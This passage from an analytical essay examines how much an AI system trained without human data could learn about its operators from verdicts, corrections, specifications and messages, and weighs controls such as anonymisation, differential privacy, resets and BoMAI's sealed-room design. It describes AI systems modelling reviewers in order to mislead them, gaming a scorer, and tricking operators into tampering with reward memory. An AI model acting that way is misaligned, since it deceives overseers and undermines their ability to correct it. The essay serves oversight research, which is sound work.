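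The footbridge team's messages would probably reveal less about the people writing them, because they are mostly about bridges. Even without reading them, though, the system could notice from their timing that the team goes quiet for part of every 24 hours and for two days in every seven. A system trained on physics might connect the first pattern with the Earth's rotation, but physics would not explain the second.

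### User models inside chat systems

In the studies of personal attributes, researchers asked a model to infer them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a chatbot infers such attributes without being asked. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, and four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

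Researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given attribute. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a chatbot's internal values, to identify the attribute. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they hadn't seen. Real people's attributes are probably harder to identify, because the language models were told to write conversations that reflected the attribute.

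A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore shifted the chatbot's internal values in the direction associated with a particular kind of user and asked it 30 questions per attribute. In at least 93% of cases, another model correctly identified the chosen kind of user from the answers. For example, the chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

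The researchers also tested the probes in conversations with 19 volunteers. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had university degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Assuming that nobody was over 64, a program that described everyone as a university-educated woman aged 18 to 64 would have scored about 86%, so the 78% is weak evidence about how much six turns reveal. The readings did become more accurate as the conversations went on, which suggests that the chatbot was learning from them.

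In a later paper, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to read a model's beliefs about its user from its internal values. This worked better than asking the model directly. The footbridge team therefore shouldn't assume that asking their system would reveal what it had learned about them.

A language model can sort users by education because it was trained on text by people with different levels of education. The footbridge system would not have that category on its first day. The closest equivalent from training without human data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that their Overcooked agent estimated its partner's skill after training with partners of different skill levels.

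### How much a verdict can carry

Feedback is easier to measure, because a verdict has few possible values. Let Y be the verdict and A whatever the system might learn about the reviewer. The verdict provides

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

bits about A. H(Y) is the system's uncertainty about the verdict beforehand, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew A. H(Y) is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible verdicts, which is 1 for a yes or no, and H(Y | A) can't be negative. A yes-or-no verdict therefore carries at most one bit. A score from one to five raises the limit to about 2.3 bits per verdict.

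Corrections can carry more information because there are more possible corrections. If a reviewer marks one of 400 parts and selects one of 20 new sizes for it, there are 8,000 possible corrections, so each can carry up to 13 bits. The system can use this without knowing any English. A written comment of 30 words would carry about 180 bits at the earlier rate of one bit per character. Much of that would concern the bridge, though comments on the system's reasoning would reveal more about the reviewer than comments on the finished design.

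Recent work on personalising chatbots shows how far a few verdicts can go. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe a method that learns a user's taste from 10 to 20 choices between two answers. The method scores an answer y to a request x for user i as

rᵢ(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … ,

where the φs are base functions, which measure qualities of an answer, and the λs are the user's weights. The probability that the user prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores.

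Suppose one base function measured brevity and another measured formality, and a user gave them weights of 2 and 0.5. If one answer scores a point higher on brevity and the other a point higher on formality, then d is 1.5 and the user picks the shorter answer 82% of the time. Even someone who knew the weights would have 0.69 bits of uncertainty about that choice. If other users are equally inconsistent, the choice gives at most about 0.3 bits of information about the user's weights, and 20 such choices give at most about 6.

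Six bits are enough to describe a person's taste here only because Shenfeld and colleagues had already learned the base functions from many other people's choices, and just the weights were missing. In a test, real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers in 67% of comparisons. The standard method, which doesn't share base functions between users, needed up to 30 times as many choices to perform as well.

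*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system could predict which of two chatbot answers real users would prefer. A system with no information about human taste would start at 50%. A model that learned one shared taste for everyone was right 78.1% of the time. The paper's own method, which used 12 earlier choices from each new user and a large pool of unlabelled answers, was right 81.0% of the time. Most of its success therefore came from what users have in common, and knowing the individual added about three percentage points. Several other personalised methods did no better than the shared model.

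Even a good method leaves much undecided after a small number of choices. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimate a user's weights as ranges rather than single values. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time, after either 10 or 25 choices. A system could therefore estimate fairly accurately how uncertain its model of a reviewer still was, and identify which further verdicts would be useful.

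The footbridge system would lack base functions for prose, but it might already have suitable ones for bridges, because weight, cost and the number of different kinds of part are properties of a design. If a reviewer's taste is roughly a weighted sum of these properties, the system could estimate it from a few dozen verdicts, much as Shenfeld and colleagues' method does. It would not have this advantage when learning which arguments the reviewer finds convincing.

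### What people leave behind in a room

Task inputs can reveal people's preferences even when nobody states them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses this information. In one example, a woman called Alice sends a household robot to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But she has been walking around the room herself and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

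The method considers different possibilities for what Alice values, written θ. For each, it adds up the probabilities of all the past routes τ that would have left the room in its present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ).

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most probable. It assumes that Alice usually takes actions that serve her values well, but sometimes takes worse ones.

To see how strong this evidence is in a simplified case with invented numbers, suppose Alice had four equally short routes across the room, two of which went through the vase. The chance that the vase would survive one crossing was 1/2 if she didn't care about it and close to 1 if she did. An intact vase therefore doubles the odds that she cares, which is one bit of evidence, and a robot that began with even odds would put the probability at 67%. If she had crossed ten times, choosing her route afresh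 each time, and the vase was still intact, the odds would be 1,024 to 1. A room that someone has used for years can reflect thousands of such choices.

In Shah and colleagues' simulation, the robot went round the vase. It also learned from other scenes. In one, a basket with two apples in it stood near some apple trees, and the robot went on picking apples though nobody had told it to. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot kept the train supplied with batteries, although the scene gave little evidence of whether people wanted the train to keep running or just disliked spare batteries.

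The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival wasn't evidence that she did, and the robot broke it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), which describes a later version of the method, uses the same room to illustrate what such a method can't learn.

All these scenes were very simple, and Shah and colleagues gave the robot three kinds of knowledge in advance: how the world changes when someone acts, which features might matter (such as the number of broken vases), and roughly how people choose actions. A system trained on physics would be strong on the first kind. If it had also learned by self-play, it might have a generic model of agents that could serve as the third. A system trained only on theorems might lack both the first and the third.

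Suppose the footbridge team supplied drawings of 200 older bridges, all with handrails. A bridge will stand without a handrail, and a handrail costs money. A system that knew this and expected designers to have goals could infer that they wanted handrails for some reason other than strength. It would learn this about designers in general, but not about its own reviewers. If no site had ever called for a steep deck, the drawings wouldn't show whether people dislike steep decks, because designers would have had no reason to draw one even if people didn't mind them.

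### Systems that seek information

The estimates so far assume that the system waits for whatever its operators provide, but it could also choose what to ask or try. Suppose a reviewer rejects any design with too many kinds of parts, and the limit could be any number from 1 to 64. If the system only submits designs with about 40 kinds and the reviewer rejects them all, it learns only that the limit is lower than that.

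A better approach is to halve the range of possible limits with each design. If the limit is 12, the system could submit designs with 33, 17, 9, 13, 11 and 12 kinds of part. The reviewer would reject the first, second and fourth and approve the others, which leaves 12 as the only possibility. Six verdicts provide the six bits needed to choose among 64 values. A consistent reviewer who handled five drafts a day would give all six verdicts in little more than a day.

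Shenfeld and colleagues' method chooses its questions in a similar way. It tracks the weights consistent with a user's answers so far, then shows the user the pair of responses for which those weights give the most conflicting predictions of the user's preference. The method does this only to serve the user better, but the same technique would help a system trying to influence its reviewers.

Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to be a pleasant conversational partner while secretly finding out the user's age, sex and location. Another copy played the users, who were instructed not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time overall and 67.9% of the time for sex. If the users were evenly split by sex, guesses that accurate provide only about 0.1 bits more information than a coin toss, so reluctant users can limit what even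 a skilled questioner learns.

A system that can search the web isn't limited to what its users tell it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of what 338 users had posted on the technology forum Hacker News, with names and direct links removed. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. These users had published links to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most people.

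The agents also searched for 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in interviews about their use of AI. They appear to have identified nine, although Lermen and colleagues couldn't fully verify the matches. Picking out one person from the population of the United States takes about 28 bits of information. The interviews didn't contain names, but they contained enough detail for an agent to recognise the right person among candidates it found online.

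A system trained without human data couldn't read the web at first. Once it could, a search tool would let it collect in minutes as much text to learn from as one footbridge team would write in 100 days, so the operators' slow pace of writing would protect them very little.

A system may also have a reason to look for information about people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that AI agents in one test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an automated program scored them.

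### Which channels reveal most

The following table compares rough upper limits on the information in a single use of each of the three channels. The specification is assumed to contain 30 numbers, each with about 100 plausible values, and the text to carry one bit per character. Only part of the information in any of these inputs is about people.

| Input | Channel | Most it could carry | What the system needs in order to use it |
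|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 10,000 words | Task inputs | 60,000 bits | English and much general knowledge of people |
| Message of 200 words | Interaction | 1,200 bits | The same |
| Specification | Task inputs | 200 bits | Physics, and some idea of agents to see why the numbers matter |
| Marked correction | Feedback | 13 bits | Knowledge of designs |
| Hour at which a message arrives | Interaction | 5 bits | A clock |
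| Yes-or-no verdict | Feedback | 1 bit | Almost nothing |

Task inputs carry the most information per use because they can include whole documents. Interaction comes second, and feedback third unless reviewers explain their decisions at length. But feedback requires the least prior knowledge of people, since a verdict is useful even to a system that doesn't know where it came from. Numerical task inputs require more, and written messages and documents require the most. The footbridge system would therefore probably learn first from verdicts, corrections and specifications, which carry little information but are usable from the first day.

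## Limiting what a deployed system can learn about people

If training without human data protects operators only for a time, they could try to extend that time by limiting what the system receives, remembers and can look up after release. Keeping a useful system from knowing enough at any moment to mislead operators is a more realistic aim than keeping it completely ignorant of people, because a few verdicts are enough to reveal some facts about a reviewer.

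The table lists seven deployment-time information controls. Some narrow a channel, while others limit how long the system keeps what it has received.

| Control | What it narrows | What still gets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in formal language | Task inputs and interaction | Numbers that suit human bodies, and the choice of tasks | Operators must spell out everything they want |
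| Removal of personal and stylistic traces | Interaction and written task inputs | The request itself, and much about people in general | Some of the meaning, and the expense of rewriting |
| Feedback from automatic checks, or of only a few bits | Feedback | What the checks test for, and patterns across many verdicts | Comments that would correct bad reasoning |
| Fixed weights | Storage only | Everything in the current input | The system can't improve with use |
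| No lasting memory | Storage only | Everything within one job, and past choices visible in old designs | Operators must repeat themselves |
| Regular resets | Storage only | Whatever arrives between resets | Lessons about the project disappear too |
| No open network access | Material the system finds for itself | Documents that operators supply | Prices, codes and research go out of date |

### Formal tasks and short verdicts

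A formal specification leaves out prose, which might mention clients and deadlines. The 30 numbers in the footbridge specification can carry up to 200 bits. If a program rounded each number to one of ten standard values, the limit would fall to about 100 bits. The program could also put the requirements in a fixed order and deliver jobs at fixed times, so that the system couldn't tell when the team goes home. But the system could still learn from the handrail what height suits human hands, and rounding the span might make the bridge too short.

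In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant explain that doing without human models would require turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on people. They thought this work should be done either by humans or by systems that don't model humans. A language model is the obvious tool for it today, but language models do model humans. Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. For example, the footbridge team might specify strength, cost and sway but forget how the underside of the deck looks from a café terrace below, which a system that understood people might have asked about.

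Automatic checks can replace most human feedback. Engineers choose what a simulator tests, but its verdicts reveal nothing about a reviewer's fatigue or habits, such as skipping appendices. If a simulator screened the drafts and passed only one in 20 to a person, a system producing five drafts a day would receive one human verdict every four working days. Collecting the 100 answers it needed to identify an operator's type would then take about a year and a half instead of four weeks. But the team would lose most of its chances to notice and correct bad reasoning.

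### Removing traces of the writer

Some jobs need prose, so operators might have another program clean it first. Commercial anonymisers mostly mask names, addresses and similar items, and they miss clues that depend on context. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used language models to find such clues as well as to remove them:

1. One model reads the text and tries to infer attributes of the writer, such as age, location and occupation.
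2. A second model receives these guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them.
3. The first model tries again with only the new text. The process ends when it can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In a test of the method on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% from comments masked by Microsoft's commercial anonymiser. After five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4, it correctly inferred 41.6%.

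The rewritten text also remained more useful than the masked text. Fifty volunteers rated how well each version preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The commercial tool scored 0.47, while GPT-4 scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. Losing that much meaning is probably harmless in a forum comment, but it might not be in an instruction about a bridge.

The 41.6% overstates how much information remained in the text, because GPT-4 could sometimes guess correctly from stereotypes. For example, it might infer that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman, even after the anonymiser has removed every direct reference to the writer's sex. Staab and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was less certain of the answers it still got right.

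Specific facts were easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46.1%. Similarly, a program can probably delete details about a system's individual operators more easily than general evidence of how people think.

Suppose a reviewer writes, "Nineteen kinds of part again, and I have to defend this to the client on Friday." An anonymiser could shorten this to "Use fewer kinds of part." This removes the client and the deadline but keeps the reviewer's preference, which is the point of the message. The system would also still be reading human language, because the anonymiser learned to write from people and replaces one human style with another.

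Staab and colleagues did not try to disguise writing style, and they do not guarantee protection against a more capable reader or one with more background knowledge. Larger models are better at finding clues, but Staab and colleagues found that they are also better at removing them. This partly answers Christiano's objection to relying on a fixed set of hidden facts, because the defence can improve along with the systems it is meant to restrict. The footbridge team could clean old records again with a better anonymiser before giving them to a more capable successor.

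### Hiding one person among many

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee where anonymisation offers none. It is meant for cases in which a developer wants to learn from many people's data without revealing much about any one of them. The developer processes the data with a procedure M that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

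P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, every result is almost as likely with one version of the person's data as with another, so nobody can learn much about that person's records from the result, however capable they are and whatever else they know.

Suppose a developer has a record of whether each of 1,000 reviewers reads appendices. Before the system receives the answers, a program flips each one with a probability of 1/4. The system is then three times as likely to receive the answer "skips" for a reviewer who skips appendices as for one who reads them, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the system started with even odds about a reviewer, that answer can raise its confidence to 75% at most.

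The system can still learn about reviewers in general. If 70% of them skip appendices, the share of reports that say so will be about

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60.

The system can use the rate at which the program flips answers to estimate the true proportion as (0.60 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.70. With 1,000 reports, this estimate will typically be within about three percentage points of the true value. The system could then predict that the next reviewer will probably miss a doubtful assumption in an appendix, even if it has never dealt with that reviewer.

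Differential privacy is meant to work this way, allowing statistics about a population while protecting individuals. For a group of k people, the guarantee weakens from a factor of e^ε to e^(kε). To protect all 1,000 reviewers together as well as the example protects one, the program would have to flip about 49.97% of the answers. The reports would then be almost pure noise, and treating verdicts the same way would remove nearly everything the system could learn from them about bridges.

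Repeated reports about one person also weaken the protection. If the program flips each report independently and eight out of ten say that a reviewer skips appendices, the odds that the reviewer does skip them rise from even to 3^6, or 729 to 1. Differential privacy is therefore poorly suited to a team of two reviewers who give verdicts for years. It better suits a developer who updates the weights using pooled logs from 1,000 teams. The developer could limit how much any one team's records change the weights and add noise to each update. That would hide one team's peculiarities but preserve what the teams have in common.

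### What the system keeps

Storage controls matter because a system that learns about people slowly can still accumulate a lot of information. If its weights are fixed, whatever it learns after release stays in records that the team can delete, but this also rules out the long-term learning that Silver and Sutton want from their agents. If the system has no lasting memory either, the team must explain its local rules again at the start of every job.

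Commercial chatbots increasingly retain information about their users. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024. In 2025, its memory expanded to draw automatically on all of a user's past conversations. A developer that removed such features for safety would sell a less convenient product than its competitors.

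Network access could make the other controls irrelevant, since the system could then find human writing for itself. The team could instead provide a fixed library of engineering codes and clean it in advance. Someone would then have to keep the library up to date and check each new document, as with any other task input.

### A budget for leaked information

The team could set a limit on how much the system may learn between resets. Let b be the number of usable bits about people that each task provides, n the number of tasks each copy of the system completes between resets, and c the number of copies that share notes. Just before a reset, the copies together hold at most

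b × n × c

bits about people. The earlier worked cases provide two thresholds for comparison. A rule about how many kinds of part a reviewer accepts took 30 bits, and a detailed model of how people behave was assumed to take a million.

Suppose the team gives the system five tasks each working day. A verdict provides 0.2 bits about people, as before. Assume that a marked correction raises this to 3 bits, and that a tenth of the 1,200 bits in a 200-word message concern people. The totals are then:

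| Feedback on each task | Bits per task | One copy, weekly reset | One copy, a year without a reset | 1,000 copies sharing notes, weekly reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.2 | 5 | 260 | 5,000 |
| Verdict and marked correction | 3 | 75 | 3,900 | 75,000 |
| 200-word message | 120 | 3,000 | 156,000 | 3,000,000 |

With verdicts alone and a weekly reset, the system stays well below the 30 bits needed for the parts rule. Without resets, it would take six weeks to reach 30 bits. With marked corrections it gets there in two days, and with written messages it needs only a single task.

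The detailed model requires much more information, a million bits. One copy wouldn't receive that much in a year, even if it received written messages and the team never reset it. But 1,000 copies that shared notes on such messages would together pass a million bits after nine tasks each, before the end of the second day. A weekly reset would come too late, and the team would also have to erase the shared notes.

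The totals for shared notes are upper limits, because copies that work with different teams will learn many of the same facts. General knowledge about people helps every copy, but knowing that one reviewer skips appendices helps only the copy that works with that reviewer. Real systems also learn less efficiently than an ideal learner, which gives the team some extra margin.

The budget can't stop the system from learning facts that take only one bit to state. At 0.2 bits per verdict, the system could learn in a day whether a reviewer reads appendices. Finding a reviewer who reads them would be easier than resetting the system daily, which would barely prevent this and would also erase most of what the system had learned about the project.

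Resets can also be incomplete. Suppose the team overlooks a store of temporary files (a cache) that permanently keeps 1% of what the system takes in about people. If the team sends only verdicts, the cache gains 0.05 bits a week and takes more than 11 years to collect 30 bits, an amount it gains in the first week if the system reads written messages. A team that lets the system read prose therefore needs much more reliable resets than one that sends only verdicts.

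Some information about people can remain even after a perfect reset of the system's memory. Suppose that every three months the developer compares 16 versions of the system and keeps the one whose designs win the most approvals. Each choice can convey up to four bits about the reviewers, so eight choices over two years can convey up to 32 bits. This is a form of the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant described. The developer could limit it by choosing between versions based on their performance in a simulator instead.

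### An agent with no reason to look beyond the room

Developers could also let a system learn about people but remove its reasons to use that knowledge outside its task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design of this kind called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between zero and one. BoMAI works in episodes and chooses its actions to maximize its reward in the current one. If the operator asks to leave, the remaining rewards become zero and the episode ends before the door opens. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside the room would earn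 BoMAI nothing.

However, BoMAI has to learn that this is so. It might instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and in which it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. Past experience can't rule out this model if nobody has tampered with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues try to make BoMAI unlikely to predict that the outside world will affect its current rewards. They do this through its prior, the starting weight given to each program that might describe its world. Each program may use only a limited amount of memory while it simulates an episode, and a program with a limit of ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between zero and one. If β is 1/2, a program that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. A program can represent the outside world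 as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory is unlimited. A program in which the outside world reacts and changes the current rewards should need more memory during the episode, so it should start with less weight.

Their safety result depends on these assumptions:

- BoMAI's list of possible worlds includes the true one.
- Any sufficiently accurate program in which the rewards depend on outside effects of the current episode needs more memory than the true one.
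- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually plan only with programs that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches one as the memory penalty becomes more severe. They don't prove how long this takes, but they argue informally that long before BoMAI knew enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world, it would learn that rewards stop when the door opens. No real computer could run BoMAI, because BoMAI has to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

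BoMAI would learn a great deal about people. It keeps its full history from one episode to the next, and Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions, and BoMAI builds an explicit model of how the mentor decides. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and does this less often over time.

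It would also have a reason to use its knowledge to influence the operator, who gives the rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise errors. They consider this a failure that people could fix by trial and error, for example by asking for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode. But if the footbridge team still missed a flaw, the team might build the bridge with that flaw.

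This design would be difficult to combine with regular resets. Both the safety result and the proof that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor rely on a history that keeps growing. If the operators erased that history after each episode, BoMAI would return to its initial beliefs, and neither result would apply. A practical system could still use the short episodes and the sealed room without the long memory, but it would need a different argument for its safety.

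### Testing whether a human model has formed

The footbridge team might want to check how much the system has learned about them without teaching it more. They could test a copy and delete it afterwards. But questions about people may lead the copy to work out something for the first time, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the deployed system had already learned it.

Another problem came up in the discussion under Christiano's 2021 post on hiding information about humans. In the scheme discussed there, an adversary program tries to extract facts about people from a system's internal states, and training changes the system until the adversary fails. This test measures what the system knows only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. In theory, the facts could be a random variable that the adversary can't observe, but that would require repeating the deployment in worlds where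 humans are different, which nobody can do.

Training the adversary to answer questions about people would teach it the facts. But if it had too little time or computing power to learn them, it might also be unable to read the form in which the system stores its knowledge.

For facts about particular operators, researchers can get around this by inventing the operators. They could write hundreds of artificial reviewers, each with a random limit on the number of kinds of part, and let copies of the system work with them. They would then train a probe to read the limit from the internal values of some copies, and test it on the others. Because the limits are random, the probe couldn't know a new reviewer's limit in advance. To check that the probe wasn't calculating the limit from a stored list of verdicts, the researchers could run the same test on an untrained network given the same list.

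*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) supports this approach. The researchers gave language models sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. Because they knew each process's rules, they could calculate what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state at every step. Simple probes recovered these beliefs from the models' internal values with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones.

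A similar test could use an artificial reviewer who rejects 80% of drafts when strict and 30% when lenient, and has a 10% chance of changing mood before each new draft. An observer who starts with even odds should put the probability of a strict mood at 73% after one rejection. This falls to 68% before the next verdict, because the mood may have changed, and rises to 85% after a second rejection. If the system's internal values followed these numbers, it would be tracking something like a reviewer's mood, even though the test used no facts about real people.

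Testing for knowledge of real operators is harder. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on 2,500 artificial conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. In the three larger of their four models, the probes ranked a user who had an attribute above one who didn't more than 98% of the time. The same probes responded to names and occupations. But the method requires examples labelled with human attributes, and a system trained without human data might group people in other ways, such as by whether they reject complicated designs, and not by gender.

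Such probes can also fail on ordinary conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on explicit statements scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. If the footbridge team trained a probe on reviewers who announce their preferences, the probe might therefore miss what the system had learned from reviewers who don't.

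Holmov and colleagues developed a method that uses a model's own answers about a user rather than facts about the user. After a conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers and insert them into a copy that receives the questions but not the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the copy gives the same answers. Simple probes trained on these 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. In one model, changing the numbers to suggest a different kind of user changed 78% of the answers, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size, which indicates that the numbers affect the model's behavior as well as what a probe can read.

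Questions for the footbridge system would have to be written in its specification language, and someone would still have to decide what to ask. Researchers could instead observe what the system does. Choi and colleagues asked a chatbot to write an imaginary biography of its user and noted the gender it chose. Their network for reading the chatbot's internal values matched this choice 73% of the time in real conversations.

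Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but its recommendations still varied with gendered cues in its stored notes. It recommended the stereotypically male job 83% of the time when the notes mentioned a sport associated with men, compared with 63% when they mentioned a sport associated with women.

The footbridge team could look for similar differences. They could give two copies of the system the same specification, telling one that the first reviewer will judge the design and the other that the second will. They would repeat this many times to allow for chance. If the designs differed consistently, the system must have learned something about the reviewers, since the specification was the same. If they didn't, the system might still know about the reviewers but have had no reason to use what it knew. Finding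 no consistent difference would therefore justify keeping the same reset schedule, but not waiting longer between resets.
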